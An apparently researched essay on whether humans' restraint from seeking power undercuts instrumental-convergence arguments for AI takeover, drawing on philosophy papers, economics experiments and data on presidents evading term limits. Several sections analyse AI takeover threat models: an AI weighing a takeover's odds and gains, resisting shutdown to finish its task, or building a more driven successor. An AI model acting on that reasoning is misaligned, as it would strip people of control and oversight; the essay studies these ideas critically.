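# Do capable humans and human institutions actually refrain from seeking power?

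## The claim that capable people do not seek power, and what each side makes of it

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to want the same means, such as resources, survival and power. Power here is the ability to get what one wants, including through control of resources or of other people. Someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to collect vintage cars could both use ten million dollars, and both would need to stay alive to make much progress. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro put the idea forward in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its standard form in 2012, both with artificial intelligence in mind. If almost any goal gives an agent some reason to gather power, then a capable enough AI system might try to take control from humanity even if nobody built it to want control and its goal is as mundane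 as making paperclips.

A natural response is to look at people. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, an introduction to the worry from a careers charity, lists the response among the standard objections: if the argument is right, why aren't all capable humans dangerously power-seeking? In premises, it runs like this:

1. Humans are capable agents, and they have goals that power would serve.
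2. Few humans seek unlimited power.
3. So capability and goals do not, by themselves, make an agent seek unlimited power.

The argument is logically valid. If someone claims that every capable agent with goals will seek total control, a few billion counterexamples should refute the claim. But hardly anyone defends a claim that strong, and the argument's force against weaker claims depends on why premise 2 is true, if it is. People may not want unlimited power, or they may want it but expect to fail or be stopped. An AI system whose values or chances of success differ from those of humans might share only one of these reasons for holding back.

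### Drives and means

In 2019, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published a well-known version of the objection in Scientific American, titled *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They think people conflate intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two evolved together in primates, whose intelligence helped them climb the hierarchy and reproduce. Horns and claws also help animals, and they argue that intelligence no more creates a desire to dominate than horns do. On their account, the urge to dominate comes from a survival instinct produced by natural selection. AI systems didn't go through natural selection, so they don't need that instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

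LeCun and Zador's evidence comes mostly from animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live largely alone, and competing males occasionally fight over females. They conclude that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence, and add that the people who seek positions of power are rarely the smartest.

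The elephant example supports the narrow point that intelligence can't be what decides how hard an animal fights for rank, since males and females of one species have much the same intelligence but differ greatly in how hard they fight. LeCun and Zador give no data for their remark about human power-seekers. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, a sceptic on other grounds, mentions in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that elected representatives are apparently a little smarter than average. That fits with LeCun and Zador's "rarely the smartest", but it is weak evidence.

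The article set off a public argument among AI researchers, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. In the passage that Parlons Futur reproduces, the robot has no hatred, emotions, survival instinct or desire for power. It still has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. A robot could likewise seek dominance as a means to its goal, without any drive to dominate.

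Russell is right about this, and it answers LeCun and Zador on the point they chose, but it establishes rather little. A robot seizing the electricity grid to stay on is far more extreme than a robot preferring to stay on, and nobody in the exchange had a way to measure the difference. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Alex Turner complained that both sides should instead have debated how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, given the environment and one's beliefs about the agent's objective.

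The evolutionary story also fits poorly with the objection it is meant to support. If evolution gave humans a drive to dominate and most of them hold back anyway, something fairly strong is restraining them. It could be conscience and affection, but evolution presumably supplied those too, so an AI system would lack them along with the drive. It could also be outside pressure from neighbours and the police.

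### How much power, and at what price

The philosopher David Thorstad offers a more careful version. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers on AI risk tend to run together:

- **Goal Realization:** power would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
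- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Bostrom's definition uses the word "implying" to move from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit. Thorstad denies that the first implies the second, since agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest to one of them. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank tomorrow, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Moving to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit takes an even larger step. Most people pursue some money, but few pursue great power at serious expense to others, and "precious few" want total and permanent control of humanity. Thorstad's explanation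 is that people expect to fail and that most of them find the prospect of world domination "rather unappealing".

The objection depends heavily on that last remark. It is an empirical claim about what people want, but Thorstad cites no survey or historical evidence and offers it as something readers will recognise. The bank example is better designed because it stipulates that the robbery would succeed, so any refusal must come from the person's values rather than fear of the risk. But it is still a thought experiment about whether one philosopher would rob one bank, and other people do rob banks.

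Grace explains the same behaviour without appealing to scruples. One of Grace's goals is some good romance. Taking over the universe would probably help with that if it took no effort or resources, but it would take so much of both that the idea is laughable for almost any human goal. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow made a similar point in 2023 about becoming a billionaire. The money would be useful, but Gallow values it less than the time it would take to get, even without counting the chance of failure.

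Thorstad and Grace agree about present-day humans but disagree about what people would do if power were easier to get. Thorstad's law-abiding philosopher would leave the money in the bank even if stealing it were safe, whereas Grace would take the universe if it required no sacrifice. So two people can behave identically for a lifetime, neither trying to take over the world, and still differ completely in what they would do with a real opportunity.

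Unwillingness means holding back because the agent does not want more power or objects morally to taking it. It includes people who settle for an option that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Inability means holding back because an attempt would probably fail or do the agent more harm than good. Laws, rivals, courts, voters and crowds are checks, which block or punish bids for power. Checks belong under inability because they make a bid less likely to succeed or more harmful to the agent, who may want power as much as ever. Grace relies on them when noting that even particularly evil people mostly do nothing too objectionable, because it isn't in their interests.

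### When an attempt is worth making

Carlsmith (2024), who is on the worried side, gives the fullest reply to the objection in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, and he concedes a good part of it. He sets out what must be true before an agent would rationally try to take over the world. The agent must be able to plan, act on its plans and stick to them, which humans often fail to do, for example after joining a gym. It must have a takeover plan among the options it considers. It must also care about outcomes in the world over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. An agent whose goal is to bring coffee within five minutes has no use for a takeover that takes longer.

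The incentives must also favour the attempt, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith breaks them into five factors. In a 2025 reworking of the framework, he applies these to an employee who wonders whether to hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. The first factor is her satisfaction with her current job and salary. The second is her ambition, meaning how much she wants $10 million if she must spend it abroad under a false name. The third is her inhibition, meaning how much she minds the lying and stealing involved. The fourth is the probability of success, which she puts at about one half. The fifth is her aversion to failure, which depends heavily on whether failing means a password that doesn't work or a prison sentence.

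Someone who stays honest because she is satisfied, not very ambitious or inhibited is unwilling to cheat. If she stays honest because she would probably fail or fears prison, she counts as unable to cheat, and auditors and the police are the checks that make her so. Carlsmith thinks ordinary human good behaviour comes from a mixture of the two. Societies make crime difficult and also teach children that it is wrong. They do not depend on people who could be trusted however much power they had, and Carlsmith doubts that such people exist ("who among us is worthy of such trust?").

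The framework also shows how much the classic case for AI takeover, made by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, depends on the single assumption that the AI can take over very easily and by many different routes. Bostrom calls a lead large enough to allow complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. If we grant the AI that advantage and a bit more, the other factors hardly matter. Failure is too unlikely to worry about, an AI with an inhibition about one route can find another, and the slightest preference for the world after takeover is enough to motivate the attempt. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI tasked with making at least one paperclip takes over the world to check, and recheck, that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith finds the example silly but instructive, because it shows how little downside Bostrom imagines takeover to have for the AI. If the attempt had a 1% chance of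 ending with the AI shut down and its one paperclip destroyed, the plan would lose its appeal.

A takeover can also be easy but unattractive. Someone might happily rule a flourishing kingdom but not want it if the only way to get it is to reduce it to a nuclear wasteland. Someone who cares about one paperclip and about spending next week with their family may skip a month-long campaign of conquest even if they have no moral objection to it.

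So the reply to premise 2 is that no human has ever had the easy and nearly certain path to total control that the argument gives the AI. Carlsmith had used a more everyday comparison in a 2021 report. Most people don't devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, since the likely return is too low for the effort, but they would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. If that is right, the way people live tells us how hard power is to get, and not much about how much they want it. The cheque is also a thought experiment, though, and each side has chosen an example that makes its preferred answer obvious, since picking up the cheque harms nobody and Thorstad's bank robbery harms somebody.

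### "Proves too much"

The day after Carlsmith posted the framework, Matthew Barnett, who is much less worried about takeover, replied in the comments. He argued that an AI that wants paperclips could sell its labour, get rich lawfully and buy a huge number of them. Taking over the world by violence would mean paying for a war against humans and every other AI whose plans the conquest would spoil, and risking total defeat.

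Barnett then used human history to argue against the claim that powerful agents with different values have a convergent incentive to take over the world violently. The claim "proves too much", Barnett wrote, because humans already live among such agents, and if it were true, history would contain far more attempts at violent takeover than it does. Barnett fully shares values with almost no one on Earth, yet the rest of the world has so far left Barnett alone.

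This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks that differing values are enough to make someone attempt a takeover. But Barnett says explicitly that the constraints are practical, not ethical, and that people refrain because war is expensive and they might lose. The scarcity of takeovers is therefore evidence that people are unable to take over, and it leaves open what they would do if war became cheap and victory certain.

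Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied, roughly, that Carlsmith's "very easily" premise removes the drawbacks and risks Barnett listed. Barnett disagreed, arguing that even an easy takeover would not be worth it if the AI calculated a net loss of one paperclip, and that as takeover becomes easier, its advantage over peaceful compromise may also shrink. Kokotajlo also objected to the word "violent", since AIs could win people over with a new ideology or lobby for a law that lets their factories boil the oceans. Barnett would count boiling the oceans as violence, but conceded that the argument did not cover a peaceful, lawful handover.

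Barnett is right that a takeover could be easy without being worthwhile. But as the effort and risk of taking over approach zero, so does the gain needed to justify it. The argument then has to rest on the claim that compromise is at least as good for the AI as control, and human history provides little evidence for or against that claim.

Leonard Dung faces the same objection in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, which argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Dung is largely unpersuaded by the appeal to humans. Dung finds it plausible that a single, unified human agent would try to take control of humanity if that person were powerful enough and cared nothing for anyone's freedom or welfare. But Dung admits that the outcome becomes hard to predict if the agent is less unified or less indifferent, which is a significant concession because real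 humans are neither unified nor indifferent.

A critic in that discussion noted that economists routinely model people, firms and countries as indifferent to one another, and that these models rarely predict war by default, because fighting destroys things the parties could have divided. Another participant replied that economists haven't agreed on what does cause wars, and suggested two possible causes. If an AI rates its chance of winning at 99% while the humans rate theirs at 50%, the two sides will together demand more than there is to divide. And a weaker side that accepts a settlement has no assurance that the stronger one won't come back for the rest later. If peace depends on both sides wanting to avoid destruction, it also requires their odds of winning to stay roughly the same.

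### How far power-seeking can be predicted at all

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) tries to work out how much of this follows from theory alone. Tarsney treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. The paper considers an agent that maximises expected utility and whose goals are drawn at random, in a way that favours no outcome over any other. Tarsney proves that if this agent chooses between two situations, one of which allows everything the other does and more, it is more likely than not to choose the one that allows more. If that situation extends the other in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

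Real choices seldom look like that, because they make some options available and rule out others. Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict what such an agent will probably choose. A case with three outcomes shows why. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving a 1/2 chance of each of the other two. Option B lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent happy with any outcome except one is certain to be satisfied under A, but has only a 4/5 chance under B. An agent happy with only one outcome has a 1/2 chance under A and a 3/5 chance under B. Which option gives more power therefore depends on what the agent wants, which is unknown.

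The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No option is better for any agent of this kind, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, unless the agent's prospects are already very good or the drawbacks of pursuing it are very large. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict relatively little in a world like the present human one, where even the most powerful individuals can't get close to absolute power, and pursuing it is dangerous and rules out a quiet private life. The proofs leave out any aversion to power-seeking as such, and they assume goals drawn at random, which human goals aren't. Given those limits, the theory predicts few attempts at total power by humans as they are now, whether or not they would want it.

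### What restraint reveals

Suppose an agent's present position is worth 1. If it attempts a takeover, it ends up with 1 + g if it succeeds, where g is the gain, and 0 if it fails. With a probability of success p, the attempt is worth p(1 + g) on average and staying put is worth 1, so the agent attempts a takeover only if p > 1/(1 + g).

| Agent | Attempts only if p exceeds | p = 0.001 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.6 |
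|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 1 | 0.5 | holds back | holds back | attempts |
| g = 99 | 0.01 | holds back | attempts | attempts |
| g below 0 | never attempts | holds back | holds back | holds back |

The agent with g below zero is Thorstad's typical person, who finds world domination unappealing or can't bear to do what it would take. The agent with g = 99 would value total control a hundred times as highly as its present life. At odds of one in a thousand, both hold back, so an observer can't tell them apart. By the same formula, if an agent holds back at odds p, an observer can infer only that its g is at most 1/p − 1. Restraint at p = 0.001 shows only that g is at most 999, which rules out almost nobody, while restraint at p = 0.6 shows that g is at most about 0.67.

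Checks can lower p, and they can also make failure worse. Suppose an agent that fails loses its position and a further 9, for prison or worse. The threshold for the agent with g = 99 rises from 1% to about 9%. For the agent with g = 1 it rises from 50% to about 91%, so at p = 0.6 this agent no longer makes an attempt. Punishment of this size deters mildly ambitious agents at almost any odds, but it deters very ambitious ones only when the odds are poor.

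Real bids for power are more complicated than a single gamble. People misjudge their chances. They often want only somewhat more money, freedom or security, and then somewhat more after that, and each step has its own p and g. The people who reach a position with good odds are also not a random sample, since many of them got there because they wanted it. The calculation still helps identify which cases are informative. The billions who have never tried to rule the world faced hopeless odds, so their restraint is compatible with nearly any desire. The informative cases are those in which the odds improved or the checks weakened, as when a president near the end of a last term finds that the courts will allow another.

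## How much power individuals want

Hardly anyone has ever had a good chance of ruling the world, so evidence about how much power people want has to come from smaller choices. Researchers have asked people starting a firm how big they want it to be, tracked what lottery winners do about their jobs, and sold volunteers power over a stranger for a few dollars. In the lottery and laboratory studies, at least, fear of the police can't explain any restraint.

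### Good enough

Economists traditionally assumed that people pick the best option open to them. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, objected that people cannot do this, because they would have to put a value on every possible outcome, rank them all consistently and often attach a probability to each. He saw no evidence that people do so when a choice is at all complicated. In his alternative, the chooser uses an aspiration level to separate satisfactory outcomes from unsatisfactory ones, looks at options one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one. A year later he called this satisficing.

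Looking for a good option instead of the best one can save a huge amount of effort. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game can go about 10²⁴ ways, but he had to examine fewer than 100 of them when he looked for a good move.

Simon's other main example is someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. The seller accepts an offer of $16,000 when it arrives alone, but would take $25,000 if both offers came in on the same day. The seller settles for less only because offers come one after another and each needs an answer before the next arrives. A person who satisfices stops searching once an option is acceptable, but may still want more.

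Simon also suggested, as what he called a vague principle, that the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. In an appendix, he calculated that a seller who knows the odds should accept no less today than the price they can expect on average by waiting. Suppose one offer comes each day, equally likely to be anything from $15,000 to $25,000, and the seller must take whatever comes on the last day. With one more day to come, the seller should refuse anything under $20,000. With ten more days to come, a seller with the same tastes should refuse anything under about $23,600, because there are more chances of a high offer.

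A satisficer who is content with a modest position may want a higher one once promotion becomes easy. Satisficing counts as unwillingness, but the point at which a satisficer stops depends partly on how hard it would be to get more, and inability depends on that too. Simon noted that the more persistent an agent is, the more it responds to failure by considering new options instead of lowering its aspirations. He offered all this as a plausible model based on everyday observation, so data are needed to show how far real people's aspirations rise.

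### Small firms and large prizes

Starting a firm is a common way to gain money and authority over other people. *What Do Small Businesses Do?* (Hurst and Pugsley, 2011) used a survey that screened 31,845 Americans in 2005 and found 1,214 who were setting up a business. Only 24.3% of them wanted the business to be as large as possible, rather than a size they could manage themselves or with a few key employees. The median founder expected to have four employees after five years, and the founder at the 90th percentile expected 29. About half cited reasons for starting such as being their own boss or setting their own hours, while about a third mentioned income.

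Most founders, then, do not want to build a large firm, though it's less clear why. Two-thirds of small American firms are in 40 narrow industries, such as plumbing, law and hairdressing, where many firms stay tiny. A plumber who knows this might sensibly not hope for more. Founders who had lowered their aspirations, as Simon describes, would give the same answers. The survey question also pairs small size with managing the firm oneself, so some founders may have chosen the small firm because they care a lot about control.

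A quarter of founders is also a lot of people, and a few owners can transform an industry even if the typical owner is content. Hurst and Pugsley point out that in retail, which consists largely of small local shops and big-box stores, a relatively small number of firms accounted for almost all the job creation between 2003 and 2005.

Lotteries are a cleaner test because chance decides who gets the money. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) used official registers to follow about 200,000 Swedish players of working age. People who buy more tickets win more and may differ in other ways, so the economists compared only players whose prize size was random, such as two people with the same number of tickets in the same draw.

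In Sweden, winning one million kronor in a lottery (about $140,000, or nearly six years of the median Swede's disposable income in 2000) lowered yearly earnings by 5.5% of the average. The drop came almost immediately and lasted more than ten years. Winners worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week, and the share of them in work fell by about two percentage points.

Someone who worked only to reach a fixed lifetime income would give up 100 kronor of after-tax earnings for every 100 won in a lottery. Cesarini and colleagues estimate that the average winner, who was 48.6 years old, would give up roughly 9. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people aim for a set amount of money and stop. But the winners don't seem insatiable either. They mostly kept their jobs and took a little more time off. They were no more likely to change employer or occupation, and although spare cash makes it easier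 to start a business, a million-kronor prize reduced income from self-employment by 7.7% of the average.

People also work for companionship and routine, and it is easier to buy comfort than influence with a million kronor. The lottery is therefore some evidence of how much people want money, but very little evidence of how much they want power over others.

### Paying to decide for someone else

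People can want power for what it brings, or because they enjoy having it. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, tried to measure the enjoyment separately. They found that the large majority of their subjects valued the right to decide beyond any material benefit from it, and in effect gave up money to keep it. But Pikulina and Tergiman (2020) point out in *Preferences for Power* that the experiment could not distinguish wanting to affect someone else's earnings from disliking having someone else affect one's own.

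It matters whether people want power to avoid interference or to control others, because everyone in a society could be free from interference at once, or nearly so, while people can only control others at one another's expense. *Decision Rights*, by Neri and Rommeswinkel, measured these motives separately and found that most participants valued decision rights because they disliked interference, not because they enjoyed freedom of choice or power over others. Social psychologists reached a similar conclusion from nine studies in Europe, the United States and India. People's experience of power as autonomy predicted how much they desired it, while their experience of it as influence over others did not. Gaining autonomy also satisfied the desire for power, but gaining influence didn't.

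If this holds outside the laboratory, many people who seek promotion would lose interest once nobody could tell them what to do. That is more reassuring about office workers than about presidents, because courts and voters constrain presidents, who can be entirely free of those constraints only by controlling everyone else.

Some people enjoy control itself. Pikulina and Tergiman paired volunteers and let only player A make decisions. A could accept $12.30 for each player, or pay for the right to set B's earnings anywhere from nothing to $16.30. Suppose A paid $1 and gave B $9. A might have wanted B to have exactly $9, so the second part of the game let A choose between that same result as a fixed package, $11.30 for A and $9 for B, and $12.30 each. A player who cared about the result would choose the package, while one who had paid for the power to choose would take the $12.30, since the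 package gave no extra power.

About 28% of players followed this last pattern. They gave up more than a tenth of their potential earnings for the power to choose, but nothing for the outcomes they had chosen. Another 8% or so cared about both, and about 47% took the most money. The 28% weren't especially cruel or kind, and the amounts they gave B covered nearly the whole range. Hardly anyone behaved this way when the recipient was a charity, or when paying only let a computer draw B's earnings at random. The attraction seems to be deciding directly what happens to another person.

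However, Player A has some influence over B even without paying. *Who wants Power?* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 2025) compared having influence with having none, using 1,800 people in six countries. Each participant first chose between two ways of dividing points between two strangers, and the researchers adjusted one division until the participant was indifferent between them. The participant could then pay to choose which of those divisions two new strangers would receive, or let somebody else choose. Someone who is indifferent between the divisions has no reason to pay unless they value choosing itself.

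Of the 1,514 people for whom this worked, 41.4% paid to keep the choice, 39.8% would pay nothing either way, and 18.8% gave up money to avoid choosing. The last group is the clearest example in this evidence of people not wanting power, since nobody was preventing them from choosing. Those who paid to choose gave up an average of 8.2% of their endowment. People who wanted power more also cared less about equality and had a more favorable view of rule by strong leaders or the army. If wanting power also makes people more likely to seek office, we can't infer much about the people who end up in charge from the average citizen.

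These experiments show that many people like having power over others even when it brings them no material gain. They can't show how this preference changes as the stakes rise. Setting a stranger's pay for an afternoon is legal and safe, and it doesn't require years of work or losing friends. Someone who pays a dollar for that power might not want to rule a country.

The experiments have a further problem as evidence against instrumental convergence, which is entirely about wanting power as a means. Gomez-Martinez and Herz deliberately removed every reason to want it that way. Someone who won't pay a cent to divide points between strangers might pay a great deal for control over something they care about. The experiments bear much more directly on LeCun and Zador's claim about a drive to dominate, and suggest that a large minority of people have at least a mild one.

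### Ability and ambition

LeCun and Zador remarked in Scientific American that power-seekers are rarely the smartest people. Even if that is true, it is weak evidence about whether ability leads people to seek power. In a population of a million, the top 2% in ability are 20,000 people. If 0.5% of them run for high office, compared with 0.1% of everyone else, the candidates will include 100 people from the top 2% and 980 others, even though those in the top 2% are five times as likely to run.

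| | People | Run for office | Share who run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smartest 2% | 20,000 | 100 | 0.5% |
| Everyone else | 980,000 | 980 | 0.1% |

These invented numbers show how three seemingly incompatible claims can all be true. More than 90% of the candidates are not among the smartest, as LeCun and Zador would expect. The smartest are five times as likely as others to run, so ability and ambition are correlated. Still, 99.5% of the smartest never run.

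Intelligence tests of politicians or chief executives would not settle whether clever people want power more than others do, because they measure only people who got the job. Voters and company boards may prefer able candidates, so office-holders could be cleverer than average even if clever people were no keener on office than anyone else.

### The genie and the lazy person

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think people underestimate their own ambitions. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, on the book's website, they describe asking people who say they have no vast ambitions to imagine finding a lamp with a friendly genie. The genie reliably gives them what they actually want and truthfully tells them about any side effects they would care about. Yudkowsky and Soares then ask whether these people could be talked into considering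 an end to malaria.

Most people would presumably say yes to the genie, though Yudkowsky and Soares report having had this conversation only "a couple of times" and give no count of the answers. The evidence from founders and lottery winners is weaker than it looks because it shows only how much effort they would put in to get more, and the genie removes the effort. Yudkowsky and Soares add that as someone becomes smarter and richer, the same effort achieves more, so a lazy person's restraint may not last. Simon's seller similarly holds out for a higher price when there is more time to wait.

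But besides removing the effort, the genie grants the wish without anyone giving orders, breaking laws or controlling other people. If power means the ability to get what one wants, accepting the wish means accepting an enormous amount of it, but it does not mean wanting to rule. A person could end malaria with a clear conscience and refuse a second wish that made them emperor, and the people who paid to avoid dividing points between strangers might well do so. The malaria question shows that many people want large changes in the world. To test whether they would take over the world to get them, the question would have to include people who object.

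Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a lazy person, who hates doing more work than necessary, would take the chance to create a servant that would work much harder, forever. Even someone who doesn't particularly mind work, and just stops when the job is done, might find building the servant as easy as doing the job. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude in *Can we just make it lazy?*, a shorter answer on the same site, that "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium", because a satisficing AI would have no objection to building a more driven one, or to curing its own laziness if that were easy enough.

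Simon's model supports part of this. A satisficer takes the first satisfactory option it finds, and Simon admitted that he had no theory of the order in which people examine their options. The rule doesn't steer an agent away from drastic options. If "build something that works harder" comes up early and looks good enough, the agent chooses it. A satisficer that also cared about not creating driven servants would reject that option, but because of that additional value rather than the satisficing rule.

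Yudkowsky and Soares expect that such a value would be hard to instil. Developers train today's models by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its performance. They predict that laziness produced this way would be superficial and would wear off as developers pushed the system towards feats like curing cancer. They also doubt that companies would pay for a lazy product. These are predictions about engineering and business, and data about humans can't test them. People cannot rewrite their own motives at will, and the people they hire want wages and have their own plans. A lazy heir who hires an ambitious manager is therefore doing something quite different from building a tireless mind to order.

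## Whether rulers give up power when they could keep it

Presidents who reach their constitutional term limit must either leave or try to stay. Many who try succeed, so those who leave have often given up a real chance to keep power.

Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, looked for every attempt by a president to stay past a term limit since 2000. In 106 countries with presidential term limits, they found 234 incumbents whose last permitted term was due to expire by August 2018. A president who extended the limit and then reached the new one counts twice, as Colombia's Álvaro Uribe does for 2006 and 2010. For each country, the researchers used news reports and earlier scholarship to establish whether the president tried to stay, how, and what happened.

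The study found 60 attempts. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their term tried to stay, and outside the strongest democracies about half did. (Sixty is 26% of 234, so the one-third figure must refer to a smaller group, presumably because some presidents died or lost office early.) In six of the 60, the change would have helped a past or future president instead of the incumbent.

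| Main strategy | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Get the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor whom the president controls | 6 | 2 |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |
| All | 60 | 40 |

None of the 60 attempts to stay past a term limit involved openly ignoring the constitution. Versteeg and colleagues think this is because anyone can tell when a president's time is up. China's government routinely violates the constitution's guarantee of free speech without amending it, but it amended the term limit before Xi Jinping reached it. A president with enough votes to change a rule has little reason to break it, so these cases are weaker evidence of respect for the rules than they appear.

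Presidents who asked for more were more likely to get it. Sixteen of the amendments proposed to abolish term limits, and all 16 passed. Another 15 proposed only to add a term, and 11 failed. If presidents differed mainly in how much power they wanted, the modest requests should have passed more easily. Versteeg and colleagues suggest instead that the strongest presidents abolish the limit because they can, while those less sure of their strength ask for less. Some of them ask for more later. Emomali Rahmon of Tajikistan won the right to run for two further seven-year terms in 2003 and had the limit removed in 2016. Simon would expect someone's aspirations to rise in this way when good options are easy to find.

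About a third of all attempts failed, and crowds stopped far more of them than judges did. In 12 of the 15 failed attempts at amendment, presidents met unexpected resistance. Four of them backed down quickly, and the other eight pressed on, often harassing their opponents. Protesters in Burkina Faso and Paraguay set fire to their parliaments. Colombia's Constitutional Court was the only national court to stop an attempt, when it blocked Uribe's bid for a third term. Niger's court tried to stop one but failed. Courts helped the president in 30% of the successful attempts.

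### Recent cases

Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political freedom, has published a newer count. *Overstaying Their Welcome* (2026) found that in at least 36 countries, the current head of state has changed the rules to stay in power or benefited from such a change. During 2025, six presidents removed obstacles to staying in office longer, five in Africa (those of Chad, Djibouti, Cameroon, Guinea-Bissau and Côte d'Ivoire) and El Salvador's. The count includes only leaders who succeeded and are still in office, so it can't be compared directly with Versteeg's third.

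One of the 36 is Yoweri Museveni of Uganda. When he took power in 1986, he said that Africa's problem was "leaders who want to overstay in power". Uganda abolished its term limits in 2005 and its age limit for presidents in 2017, and Museveni, at 81, is still president. He may have been insincere in 1986, or he may have changed his mind. Either way, a promise to leave made decades in advance is poor evidence that a ruler will be unwilling to keep power.

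El Salvador's constitution used to forbid consecutive presidential terms. Nayib Bukele, president since 2019, won a second term in 2024 after the Constitutional Chamber allowed him to run. The advocacy group HRF (2026) calls the judges loyalists. International IDEA's *Legislative Assembly approves indefinite presidential re-election* (2025) records that in July 2025 the legislature abolished term limits, lengthened the term to six years and brought the next election forward to 2027, ratifying the changes without debate. The electoral tribunal has registered Bukele as a candidate for a third consecutive term, according to Europa Press' *El TSE de El Salvador oficializa la inscripción de la candidatura* (2026). Colón Santiago and Ramazzini report in *Bukele Seeks Third Term in February Facing No Opposition* that he had told a Spanish YouTuber he would stay another ten years if it were up to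 him.

In the United States, the 22nd Amendment bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. Donald Trump said in an interview that he would "love to run again" but that "the language is very exacting", according to the Free Press Journal's *'I'd Love To Run Again If I Had Chance'* (2026). Taken at face value, his remarks mean that he wants the office and the amendment is stopping him. In October, though, he told a rally that he thought he had the right to run again, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says He Has a Right to Run Again Despite Two-Election Limit* (2026). Versteeg and colleagues did not count his earlier jokes about staying in office as an attempt to do so, because an attempt requires concrete steps.

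### Deterred or unwilling

The simplest explanation of the gap between the strongest democracies and the rest is that presidents in strong democracies would fail if they tried to overstay. But political culture could produce the same gap. If politicians have grown up thinking it shameful to overstay, they will leave even when nobody could make them. Selection could too, because parties and voters in those countries may turn away anyone who seems likely to cling to office. Freedom House reports that over 85% of the presidents who prolong their rule govern countries it rates Not Free, but that figure is partly circular, because a president who abolishes term limits and fills the courts with loyalists makes the country less free.

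Uribe's two attempts to stay in power are a useful comparison because the man and the country are the same. He succeeded in 2006, but in 2010 a court stopped him and he left. Anyone who counted peaceful departures as restraint would include his. On Versteeg's rounded figures, out of every nine presidents who reached the end of their term, six left without trying to stay, two stayed, and one tried to stay and failed. So roughly one in seven of those who left had tried to stay.

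Some of the other six were deterred. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana admitted that he had wanted to stay but did not try because he knew it would never work. The data do not distinguish him from a president who wanted to leave. Versteeg and colleagues expect such cases to be common, since any president nearing the end of a final term is likely to weigh the chances of success, and a failed attempt uses up political capital and damages a legacy. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil is more likely to have been unwilling to stay. He dismissed his supporters' proposal for a third consecutive term, though he returned to the presidency in 2023, which Brazil allows after a gap.

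Almost all presidents spent years seeking office, so the share who try to keep it must overstate how often capable people in general would try to keep power. Their ambition also makes it more impressive that, outside the strongest democracies, about half made no serious attempt to stay. It is hard to believe that everyone who left faced hopeless odds.

### Dictators and the people they depend on

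A dictator has already escaped elections and independent courts, so one might expect to find unrestrained power here. Most dictators don't have it. No one person can arrest a crowd or run an army, and Svolik (2012), in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, argues that dictators therefore share power with allies such as generals, party leaders and old elites. Those allies are usually the ones who remove them. Svolik looked at authoritarian leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008 by some route other than natural death or a constitutional process. For 303 of them he could establish how it happened:

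| How the dictator lost office | Leaders |
|---|---|
| Removed by regime insiders | 205 |
| Popular uprising | 32 |
| Stepped down under public pressure to democratise | 30 |
| Assassination | 20 |
| Foreign intervention | 16 |

Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers carried it out. Even some of the uprisings depended on insiders. Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu fell within days of protests spreading across the country in 1989 because the army refused to keep using force against the protesters.

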